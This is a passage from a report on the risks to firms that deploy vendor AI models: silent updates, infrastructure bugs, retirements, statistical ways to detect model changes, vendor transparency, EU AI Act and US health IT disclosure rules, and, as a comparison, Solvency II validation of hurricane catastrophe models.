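By then, OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in a year, all under the same name. Firms whose staff worked in ChatGPT got these updates automatically, but firms could avoid them by using a pinned release through OpenAI's programming interface (API). Even in the API, a model name may not refer to a pinned release. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under a name that OpenAI can move to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

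### Faults in the vendor's servers and software

Pinning a model version cannot protect a deployer from faults in how the vendor runs it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another, a wrong setting on some servers, corrupted text as the model generated it. The third, in the compiler that translates programs for the chips, disrupted the selection of the most likely next words.

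The faults were difficult to diagnose because they overlapped and affected different models on different hardware. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped isolate the bugs. The log dates one fault from August 5 to September 4. That fault affected only a small percentage of requests until August 29, so a deployer that tested only once, in mid-August, would probably have found nothing wrong.

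A deployer that buys a finished product also depends on the software around the model. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce waiting times, then reversed this five weeks later because users preferred better answers to faster ones. Anthropic also introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning during a task, which made the model forgetful. Firms that called the same models through the API had neither problem.

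### Retirements and lost access

Vendors retire old models partly to free computing capacity for new ones. Anthropic told customers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, and requests to it now fail. The model's pinned name is dated September 29, 2025, so that version lasted about 14 months. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly a year from the date in its name. By comparison, RMS had gone about eight years without rebuilding the wind part of its hurricane model before it released version 11 of that model.

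The date a deployer loses access to a model can depend on where it bought that access. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 but keep it in the API. Business customers could keep using it in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's help pages. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, scheduled automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments to start on March 9, with retirement on March 31 (*OpenAI API Changes & Updates*). OpenAI's own API will serve the model until January 14, 2027.

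When a provider automatically replaces a retired model, the deployer's software keeps running, but no error message alerts the deployer to the change. From December 1, 2026, Google sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and charges that model's price, according to oaoage's Japanese-language list of model retirements, *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*. A firm that does not follow Google's notices may change models without knowing it.

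Sometimes a customer loses access to a model that the vendor still offers to others. Soon after the Gemini redirect, Google paused free API access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, citing high demand. Some developers had switched to an experimental model name that still reached the March model, and the pause cut off that name too. They could move to Vertex AI, but access to it there was severely limited.

OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on the customer's own examples, in stages. In May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it. In July it excluded those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model, and in January 2027 it will stop the remaining customers from creating new ones. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the models they are built on. A deployer that planned to retrain its model each year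 will have to redesign its system, even though nothing is wrong with the model.

### What vendors promise about notice

The notice periods differ widely. The figures below come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's current terms, from the model vendor ModelsLab's account of Google's policy on previews, and from DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts other vendors' models.

| Vendor and type of model | Stated minimum notice | Recent example |
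|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, general models | 6 months | GPT-5: June 11 to December 11, 2026 |
| OpenAI, specialised variants | 3 months | GPT-5.3-Codex: October 1, 2026 to April 1, 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | Sometimes only about 2 weeks | GPT-5.5-cyber-preview: November 5, 2026 to February 1, 2027 |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027 |
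| Google, previews | 2 weeks | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: February 26 to March 9, 2026 |
| DigitalOcean, hosted models | 14 days | |

Vendors do not always keep to these notice periods. Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and moved the "latest" alias to its successor three days before the shutdown. OpenAI reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. It announced the retirement of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead, although both appear to be general models.

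Anthropic has shortened the notice it gives before retiring a model. Its terms from about September 2024, *Model Deprecations*, promised six months' notice and guaranteed that each new model would be available until a stated date at least a year after launch. The company now promises 60 days' notice, and it gave between 60 and 62 days for each retirement it announced in 2026. It still publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is November 9, 2027. But the earliest date for Claude Haiku 4.5 passed in October 2026, so a firm that uses it can count on only 60 days to choose a replacement, test it, adjust its prompts and get internal approval.

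### Detecting a change from outside

The deployer's simplest check is to regularly run a fixed set of cases with known answers and track the error rate. This measures what the deployer cares about, but frequent runs get expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a volunteer project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

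Their own method is much cheaper. Some vendors return, along with the answer, the logarithms of the highest probabilities from which the model chose each token (a word or piece of a word). Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record these log probabilities. The numbers vary a little from one request to the next even when the model has not changed, so the method compares averages over two batches of requests:

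S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

Here *n* is the number of different tokens that appear in the replies, and āᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in each batch. If a token's probability falls from 90% to 80%, its log probability falls by about 0.12. To test whether S is larger than chance would produce, the program shuffles the requests between the two batches many times and recalculates S each time. If few of the shuffles give a value as high as the original, the model has probably changed.

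Chauvin and colleagues tested this on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models. In the table, the detection score is the probability that a changed model scores higher than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The cost is for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
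| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

They then watched 189 real endpoints, the addresses at which vendors and hosting companies serve models, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of these affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. Two of the companies they asked about earlier suspected changes refused to give details, and two did not reply.

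The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes in a combined 6.9 years of observation. At the average rate there would have been about six, with a roughly 0.3% chance of seeing none, so OpenAI's endpoints seem to have been more stable than most. But the monitoring used a deliberately cautious threshold, flagging a change only if S exceeded 1, meaning the typical token's probability had moved by a factor of about 2.7. Smaller updates could have gone unnoticed.

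The method's main limitation is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many vendors, returned. A vendor can also obstruct the method by setting a minimum output length. In September 2025, GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter began to require at least 16 tokens of output, though OpenAI's own API still accepted one.

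Model equality testing needs only the text of the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt from two sources and ask whether both could come from the same model. Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(old, old′)] + E[k(new, new′)] − 2 × E[k(old, new)]

E is the average over pairs of answers to the same prompt, and *k* is the number of positions where the two answers have the same token. Suppose two answers from the same source, old or new, match in 30 of 50 positions on average, but an old and a new answer match in only 24. Before scaling, the statistic is 30 + 30 − 2 × 24 = 12. It would be close to zero if the sources were identical.

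The test caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, using 25 prompts and about ten answers to each. The alterations included compressing the weights to save computing power and adding a hidden watermark to the text. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies offered Meta's Llama models. At 11 of the endpoints, the output differed from that of the weights Meta had published. Some differed more from the original than an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1.

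Vendors such as Anthropic do not publish their models' weights, so a deployer has to check for changes by comparing new answers with saved ones. For AI agents, which act by calling tools such as a search engine, the choice of tool may matter more than the wording of an answer. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore applies the same kind of statistical comparison to the tools an agent selects.

Log-probability tracking and model equality testing can detect that a model has changed, but not whether the change is good or bad for a deployer's business. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their method as an alarm that prompts a fuller investigation. For an insurer that uses a model to sort claims letters, this would mean rerunning its own test cases.

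### Testing two versions on the same cases

Suppose the insurer has 400 letters with known correct answers. The old version gets 20 wrong (5%) and the new one gets 32 wrong (8%).

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 360 | 20 | 380 |
| Old version wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 368 | 32 | 400 |

If the insurer had tested each version on a separate random sample of 400 letters, it would have only the two error rates to compare. The average error rate is 6.5%, so the usual test gives

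z = (0.08 − 0.05) / √(0.065 × 0.935 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.03 / 0.0174 ≈ 1.7

By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if z is above 1.96. When both versions are equally good, a difference that large in either direction occurs less than 5% of the time. The insurer would conclude that the rise might be due to chance. One sample may have contained harder letters than the other.

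Because both versions saw the same letters, the insurer can remove that source of doubt. The 372 letters that both versions got right or both got wrong do not help to show which version is better. The other 28 do, and if the versions were equally good, about half of these should be newly wrong and half newly right. The paired test, known as McNemar's test, measures how far the split is from even:

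z = (20 − 8) / √(20 + 8) = 12 / 5.29 ≈ 2.3

This is above 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. An exact calculation, which treats each of the 28 letters as a coin toss, gives a 3.6% chance of a split at least this uneven. If the insurer had used separate samples, it would have needed about 520 letters in each for the same difference in error rates to be significant.

The test depends on the imbalance between the two groups, not on how many answers changed, because a model can give different answers to the same input. The paper on disposition drift cites repeat tests by Chen and colleagues in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At 7.0%, the insurer would see 28 changed answers out of 400 without any update, but on average these changes would improve the results as often as worsen them. The insurer can measure its own rate of such changes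 by running the old version twice.

If a new version corrected the results for 20 letters and introduced errors in 20 others, z would be zero, but 40 customers would be treated differently. RMS version 11 similarly shifted estimated losses between states while barely changing the total. The insurer should therefore read the letters whose results changed. If most of the new errors are in handwritten letters, for example, it can send handwritten letters to its staff and use the new version for the rest.

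The paired test requires the old version's answers. An insurer that saved them along with its 400 letters can still run it after the vendor retires the old version or replaces it without notice.

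## What AI vendors must tell the firms that deploy their models

An insurer can learn a good deal about a foundation model by testing it on old claims letters. But only the vendor can tell it what data the vendor trained the model on, how the model performed in the vendor's tests, which failures the vendor has already found, when the model will change, and whether the vendor considers it suitable for sorting claims letters. Vendors publish some of this information, often in a report called a model card or system card, released with the model. Laws now require them to disclose some of the rest, though often to someone other than the deployer.

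### What vendors publish and withhold

The broadest measure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover the resources that went into the model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Seven companies reported on themselves. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their results, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

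IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The best-known vendors scored much lower: Anthropic got 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024, but the two figures are hard to compare. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and the researchers tightened others that had rewarded empty statements, such as that a language model can generate text. Half as many companies submitted their own reports, and companies that do so tend to score higher. But some disclosure did shrink. AI21 Labs reported the computing power and energy used to train its models in 2024 but not in 2025.

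Many of the indicators matter little to a deployer, which can sort claims letters without knowing how much water the vendor used for cooling. The results that bear on the insurer's questions are these:

| Deployer's question | What the 13 companies published |
|---|---|
| What data did the vendor use for training? | Eight gave no size, languages or subjects for the data |
| How well does the model perform? | Twelve published capability tests, but only two gave the code and prompts needed to repeat them |
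| Where does it fail? | Four published risk tests at release, and three published tests of whether their safeguards work |
| When will it change? | All kept a change log, but at least six had no published policy on versions and retirements |
| What is it for? | All listed permitted and prohibited uses |

The vendors disclosed the most information when doing so helped them. Good test results attract customers, and published terms of use help a vendor defend itself in court. But a published list of risks could help someone sue the vendor.

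No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so even the published results are hard to use. Suppose a vendor reports a score of 88%, but half the questions were in the training data and the model got 98% of those right. It then got only 78% of the others right, and none of the insurer's letters will have been in the training data.

The index covers companies' flagship models as of May 2025. Vendors have since replaced many of them, so some entries may be out of date, but the differences between companies are more likely to last. The three top scorers all sell to other firms, although one company declined to take part because it thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a business that does so. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more transparency because they take on the model's risks. But selling to businesses does not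 guarantee openness, since Amazon also does so and scored 39.

### Documentation for firms that build on a model

The EU's AI Act requires vendors to give information to "downstream providers", the firms that build AI systems on a vendor's model. An insurer that built its own letter-sorting system through the vendor's interface would probably count as one. If it bought a finished product instead, the documentation would go to the product's maker, and the insurer would be only a "deployer" under the Act.

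Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to document their models well enough to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to let them meet their own duties under the Act, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers*. The minimum contents are modest for such a demanding standard. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, licence, input and output formats, and the tools needed to connect it to other software. Vendors must also describe the type and origin of their data and how they prepared it. The list does not include test results, error rates or known failures.

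Most large vendors follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. By late 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer had signed it in full, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed. The Code comes with a form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies who may see each entry:

| Entry | Firms that build on the model | Authorities, on request |
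|---|---|---|
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The AI Office gets the figure to two significant digits |
| Origin of the data | Ticked boxes, such as "web crawling" or "user data" | The boxes, plus how the vendor obtained and selected the data |
| Languages, regions and subjects in the data | No | Yes |
| Steps taken to detect bias in the data | No | Yes |
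| Training methods and the reasons for them | No | Yes |

An insurer in Lisbon could therefore learn from the form that the vendor had crawled the web, but not how much Portuguese text it had collected. The form recommends about 200 words on intended uses and 20 on the model's architecture. A careful buyer could find almost as much on the vendor's website.

The Code's provision for follow-up questions is more useful. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, commits signatories to give downstream providers, on request, the further information necessary to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The vendor must normally reply within 14 days, but may protect its trade secrets. The insurer could ask, for example, whether the vendor has tested the model on scanned handwriting and what the error rate was. But the insurer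 has to know what to ask, and the vendor could dispute whether the information is "necessary". Signatories must also update their documentation when a model changes and keep the old versions for ten years, which would help a firm reconstruct why it trusted a model that later failed.

These documentation duties do not cover vendors that release a model under a free and open-source licence, unless it is one of the powerful models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Compared with a customer of a closed model, a firm that runs an open-source model on its own machines can test it more freely but may receive less documentation.

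### Cooperation and instructions for high-risk uses

The Act requires more when an AI system is "high-risk". This category includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but probably not a system that sorts letters about damaged roofs.

If a bank buys a general-purpose assistant and turns it into a tool for assessing loan applicants, Article 25 makes the bank the provider of a high-risk system and requires the assistant's original provider to help it comply. Under the regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), this help must include adequate technical documentation, disclosure of "known limitations and failure modes" and targeted access for testing and validation. This is much closer to what a deployer needs than the list in Annex XII. But the original provider is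 exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms of use might be enough.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any company that supplies a component of it, specifying the information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* that, in March 2026, members of the European Parliament were pushing to extend the cooperation duties to vendors of general-purpose models and to punish breaches. The final text added "AI model" to the list of components and made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

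Deployers of high-risk systems have their own duties under Article 26. They must use the system according to the provider's instructions, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* sets out. They must also assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, employers must tell workers before using such a system on them, and public authorities must register their use. The provider's instructions must include the system's accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous, so these deployers will receive some test results.

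But Article 26 does not require the deployer to check those results on its own cases before it starts. A bank could follow the instructions and keep its logs without ever finding out whether the stated accuracy holds for its own applicants. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an IAPP article by a consultant who helps such firms prepare for the Act, says that deployers often lack records of how they use and monitor their systems, and attributes this to the misconception "That is the vendor's job".

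### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. A week before that date, the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 amendment, postponed them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explains that the technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their supervisory systems.

| Duty | Who owes it | When it applies |
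|---|---|---|
| Support for staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Vendors and deployers | Since February 2025, in weaker form since July 27, 2026 |
| Model documentation (Article 53) | Vendors of general-purpose models | Since August 2025 |
| Cooperation and written agreements (Article 25) | Vendors and other suppliers, and providers of high-risk systems | December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |
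| Instructions, oversight and logs (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |

The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, gained the power to enforce the model documentation rules for new models in 2026 and will gain it for existing models in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The Omnibus did not change these rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises businesses that the Omnibus's delay to other rules gives them more time but does not materially reduce the work.

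Some firms may have much less work to do, because the high-risk rules will cover a system already in use before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, but a bank that launches its loan tool in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years. However, vendors retire models after a year or so, and it is unclear whether moving the tool to a new model would count as a significant change. If it did, few systems built on foundation models would stay exempt for long.

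### Labels on predictive tools in American hospitals

The United States has no general law like the AI Act, but its health department has tried to inform people about the AI they use. The department certifies the software in which hospitals and doctors keep patients' records. In January 2024 its certification office, ONC, issued a rule with new requirements for "decision support interventions", such as a tool that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis (ONC, 2024).

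By December 31, 2024, developers of certified software had to provide "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supplied. These include who developed and paid for the tool, its intended use, the uses it is unsuited to, and descriptions of the training and test data. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users must be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen by clicking through or following a link. A nurse who doubted a warning about a child could then check whether the developer had designed the tool for adults.

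The rule covers tools that developers supply as part of their certified software, but not tools that a hospital adds from another company. ONC dropped a proposal that the software should clearly indicate when source attributes from other parties are missing, according to Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2*. A user may therefore see a prediction without its source attributes or any warning that they are missing.

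The office, now called ASTP/ONC, wants to abolish these labels. Its proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria, revise seven and "fully remove" what it calls the AI model card requirements. Those requirements would end on the day the final rule is published (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, the office cites the government's policy of deregulating AI and a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

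### Whether disclosure produces understanding

The second reason is serious, but it is weak evidence that labels are useless. Law firms were already analysing the proposal in January 2026, about a year after the deadline for providing the labels, so there had been little time to demonstrate a benefit. The labels are also probably better suited to the hospital staff who choose the tool than to a doctor with a patient in the room, because those staff have more time to read them and more power to reject the tool.

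Disclosure can still fail when the reader is willing and the information is correct. Suppose the vendor reports that its model flags 90% of urgent letters and wrongly flags 10% of the others. In the vendor's test, half the letters were urgent, so 90% of the flagged letters really were urgent. The share of flagged letters that are urgent is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

where *s* is the share of urgent letters that the model flags, *f* is the share of other letters that it flags, and *p* is the share of all letters that are urgent. At the insurer, only 5% of letters are urgent. Out of 1,000 letters, the model correctly flags 45 of the 50 urgent ones and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 flagged letters, or 32%, are urgent.

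The vendor's disclosure was useful because the insurer could not have worked this out without the two rates. The insurer also needed a figure of its own and someone who knew how to combine it with the vendor's rates. The answer is right only if those rates hold for the insurer's letters, and the vendor cannot establish that in any document. RMS's industry-wide advance figures failed individual insurers in 2011 for the same reason.

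Some disclosures need much less interpretation. The insurer can act on a warning that the model misreads handwriting, or on the date it will be retired, without knowing how the model works. Information about known failures and planned changes is therefore more useful to most deployers than the architecture or number of parameters, which Annex XII does require.

The EU has also lowered its expectations of deployers' understanding. Article 4 originally required firms to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, firms have had to take measures that support AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee any individual's level. Lawmakers thought the stricter duty was unsuitable for some firms and a burden on small ones in particular.

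### What a contract can add

A firm can try to obtain by contract what the law does not give it. Three kinds of term would help the insurer most.

A notice clause could require the vendor to give more than its standard warning before it retires a model, and to keep the old version available while the insurer tests the new one. An incident clause could require the vendor to report faults that affected the insurer's requests, with dates. When Anthropic's servers corrupted some answers in August 2025, a customer could have used such a report to find the affected letters and sort them again. An audit clause could let the insurer, or an independent auditor it pays, inspect the vendor's test records.

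Small buyers rarely get such terms, mainly because each exception costs the vendor about the same whatever the customer pays. If an audit takes $20,000 of the vendor's staff time, that is 0.4% of a $5 million contract but 40% of a $50,000 one. The vendor will offer the small customer its standard terms, and the customer will usually accept them because other vendors also offer small customers their standard terms. Even groups that represent banks complain about dominant vendors.

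The written agreements under Article 25 should reduce this problem for high-risk systems, because a vendor that supplies a model for such a system will have to agree terms with even its smallest customers. The Act leaves the details to the two parties, guided by the "generally acknowledged state of the art", and lets the AI Office recommend voluntary template terms. A good template would help a small firm with no lawyers who specialise in AI. For uses that aren't high-risk, small buyers could ask for something cheaper for the vendor, such as a single independent audit each year whose report goes to every customer.

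Vendors also need information from the firms that deploy their models. IBM and Writer told Wan and colleagues that they lack information from deployers about how much those firms use the models and for what purposes. A vendor that is not told about misread letters cannot warn its other customers about them.

### Trade secrets, security and confidential disclosure

Vendors have real reasons for withholding information. A company that has spent heavily on data and computing power does not want competitors to copy its methods. Copyright holders are suing several vendors over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, so publishing a detailed list of sources could be expensive. A precise account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would also help attackers, not just customers.

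IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can publish almost everything and stay in business. But IBM put the cost of building its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, so it had less to protect than a vendor that spends far more on a single model. The security argument for withholding information has limits. Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both published enough about how they protect their models' weights to earn the point for that indicator.

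Vendors have the strongest case for secrecy about training data and methods, which deployers can mostly do without. Their case for withholding error rates on common business tasks is much weaker, because a competitor could measure those rates by buying access to the model, and knowing them would hardly help an attacker.

Vendors can also disclose sensitive facts in confidence to regulators or reviewers. Authorities that request the restricted entries in the EU's form must protect trade secrets, and the Commission has the power to examine the models themselves. In insurance, the team that reviewed RMS's hurricane model for Florida saw more of it than any client did. Confidential disclosure protects the vendor, but it helps deployers only if the reviewers publish usable conclusions, such as which tasks the model is fit for.

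A vendor could instead show its test records to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The insurer would then see the evidence but could not discuss what it found with other insurers, who might have noticed the same fault.

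## How insurers were made to validate vendor catastrophe models

A vendor's documents help an insurer only if the insurer's staff read them and check them against their own business. Solvency II, an EU law on insurers' capital and management, made this checking a legal duty for some insurers. The EU adopted the law in 2009 and has applied it since 2016.

Under Solvency II, an insurer must hold enough capital to cover a 1-in-200-year loss. It can calculate the amount with a standard formula or, if its supervisor approves, with an internal model, which is the insurer's own calculation of all its risks, from storms to falling share prices. An insurer with many policies in hurricane-prone areas usually gets the storm loss estimates for its internal model from a vendor's catastrophe model.

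### No exemption for a bought model

Under Article 126 of Solvency II, using a third party's model or data is no "justification for exemption" from the tests for internal models, according to *External models and data* in the online rulebook of EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. Supervisors will not accept the external model or data as adequate unless the insurer can demonstrate a detailed understanding of them, including their limitations. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015), which fills in the details of the law, also requires the insurer to keep monitoring those limitations. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU, and it is now in the PRA Rulebook's *External Models and Data* (2016).

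Larson points out in *How to Review External Models and Data Embedded in the Modelling Framework* that the law does not clearly define an "external model". But Article 126 covers data as well as models, so an insurer would struggle to argue that a table of loss estimates from its broker falls outside it.

Articles 120 to 125 contain six tests:

| Test | What the insurer must show | Example for a bought hurricane model |
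|---|---|---|
| Use | Managers rely on the model to run the business | Underwriters use the same loss estimates as the capital calculation |
| Statistical quality | The data and methods are sound, and the model covers all material risks | The insurer has recorded its buildings correctly |
| Calibration | The capital figure gives the protection of a 1-in-200 standard | Hurricane losses feed into a one-year figure at that level |
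| Profit and loss attribution | The model's risk categories explain actual profits and losses | The insurer can trace a bad year to hurricanes, if they caused it |
| Validation | Regular tests compare results with experience and vary the main assumptions | The insurer compares modelled losses with its claims |
| Documentation | A written account covers the theory, the assumptions and the known failures | The file lists the types of loss that the vendor left out |

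The use test discourages an insurer from keeping one model for its supervisor and another for its business. It also makes the board responsible for ensuring that the model still fits the insurer's risks, according to EIOPA's *Use test*. *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) requires the model to cover all material risks, so an insurer cannot ignore a type of loss just because its vendor does not model it.

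Profit and loss attribution can reveal such omissions. If an insurer's actual loss on American property is at the 98th percentile of the model's predictions, either the insurer had a one-in-fifty year or the model missed something. One such result proves little, because an insurer with 20 independent lines of business has a 33% chance of at least one result that extreme in any year, even if its model is perfect (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 0.33).

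### A hurricane portfolio at Lloyd's

In July 2012, Lloyd's of London, a market of separately funded insurers called syndicates, showed its members what validation might look like. *External Catastrophe Model Validation* (2012) validates RMS version 11, the update that had disrupted insurers the year before, for an imaginary insurer. Lloyd's used RMS's real documents but invented the insurer's results and some of its conversations with RMS. It warned that the example was neither an endorsement of the model nor a checklist, and an insurer with little hurricane business could do far less.

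The imaginary insurer has three books of business. It insures commercial buildings directly, including many schools in Texas, Florida and elsewhere on the Gulf coast. It sells cover through agents, mostly to homeowners in the north-east, and it reinsures American insurers.

The insurer starts by reading RMS's documents and recording what RMS did separately from its own opinion of it. It uses the documents to decide where to concentrate. About 59% of the rise in the industry's 1-in-100 loss came from RMS's new near-term storm frequencies, which are its forecast for the next five years. Both the old and new versions forecast about 20% more hurricanes reaching land than the long-term average, but the increase for major hurricanes (Category 3 and above) grew from 22% to 39%. Florida's reviewers had approved the model's long-term wind calculations but did not review the near-term frequencies or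 storm surge, so an insurer that relied on their approval would have had no assurance about the largest cause of its higher losses.

### Checking the storm frequencies

Some of the statistical models behind RMS's forecast predict how many hurricanes will form in the Atlantic and use a constant share to estimate how many will reach the United States. The imaginary insurer tests whether the share is constant with public records of storms and sea temperatures. It finds that more storms form when the sea is warmer but finds no matching rise in the number of hurricanes that reach land. RMS replies that it knows of no published evidence that the share has changed.

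Hurricane counts vary too much by chance for the records to settle the question. Roughly six major hurricanes strike the United States in an average decade, and a 39% increase would raise that to about eight. Chance alone changes the number by about 2.4 (the square root of six) from one decade to the next, so ten years of data could easily hide a real increase or suggest a false one. According to Lloyd's, hurricane scientists who met RMS in February 2012 found its method thorough but wanted more research on the share of storms that reach land.

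The insurer also compares the model's average annual loss with the average from replaying the storms of about the last 110 years. In vendors' filings with Florida's reviewers, version 11's average for residential property was $3.47 billion, 30% above the historical $2.67 billion. Three rival models exceeded their own historical averages by 22% to 28%. RMS said the difference arose because the record is too short to contain every kind of disaster.

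This explanation is plausible. The five invented hurricanes used earlier to explain average annual loss cause an average of $278,000 in losses a year. There is a 72% chance that 110 years would pass without the Category 5 storm, and losses over a period without it would average only about $233,000 a year. A correct model's estimate would then be 19% higher than the historical average.

The imaginary insurer then tests RMS's explanation by removing every simulated event rarer than 1 in 111 years and comparing the averages again. The historical average is now 83% of the modelled one, up from 73%, so the rarest events account for less than half of the gap. Luck may explain some of the rest, and the insurer marks the question for further investigation.

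Validators can make mistakes too. Lloyd's reports that near-term frequencies raised the average annual loss by about 25% in the old version of the model and 41% in the new one. It then concludes that applying the old increase to the new version would lower the near-term result by around 35%. The correct figure is 11%, because 1.25 divided by 1.41 is 0.89, and a second reader who repeated the calculation would have caught the error.

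### Testing the model on the insurer's own portfolio

Once the insurer understands the model, it checks whether the model suits the properties it insures. Their geographic spread is similar to that of the properties in RMS's industry database. Few are factories or farms, so the insurer does not test how the model treats those. The schools it insures need closer attention because RMS has greatly increased its damage estimates for schools.

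Sensitivity tests show which assumptions matter most for the insurer's own buildings. The imaginary insurer runs its policies repeatedly, changing one setting each time. Removing basic details such as a building's age and construction has the largest effect and raises the estimated losses, so the insurer has a good reason to collect better data. Replacing the near-term storm frequencies with long-term ones has the next largest effect. Storm surge also matters, but by different amounts in the three books:

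| Increase in loss when surge is switched on | Average annual loss, version 9 | Average annual loss, version 11 | 1-in-250 loss, version 9 | 1-in-250 loss, version 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct commercial business | 4% | 13% | 2% | 6% |
| Business sold through agents | 9% | 19% | 10% | 21% |
| Reinsurance | 5% | 11% | 5% | 10% |

RMS had published similar tests on its industry-wide portfolio, in which surge changed losses by 12.4% and near-term frequencies changed them by 24.8%. The imaginary insurer's results are slightly higher, which it expected because the business it sells through agents is closer to the coast. It concludes that RMS's own validation should broadly apply to its portfolio. If the results had been very different, the insurer would have needed to do much more of the validation itself.

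### Why past claims were a poor guide

Solvency II requires insurers to test their models against experience, as EIOPA's *Validation standards* sets out. The obvious test is to compare modelled losses from past hurricanes with the claims the insurer paid. The imaginary insurer finds that it no longer covers six of the ten clients with the largest losses from Hurricane Rita in 2005. It has also shifted its business away from beachfront property and raised deductibles, so its old claims are a poor guide to its current business. Modelled losses are close to past claims only for the parts of the portfolio that have not changed.

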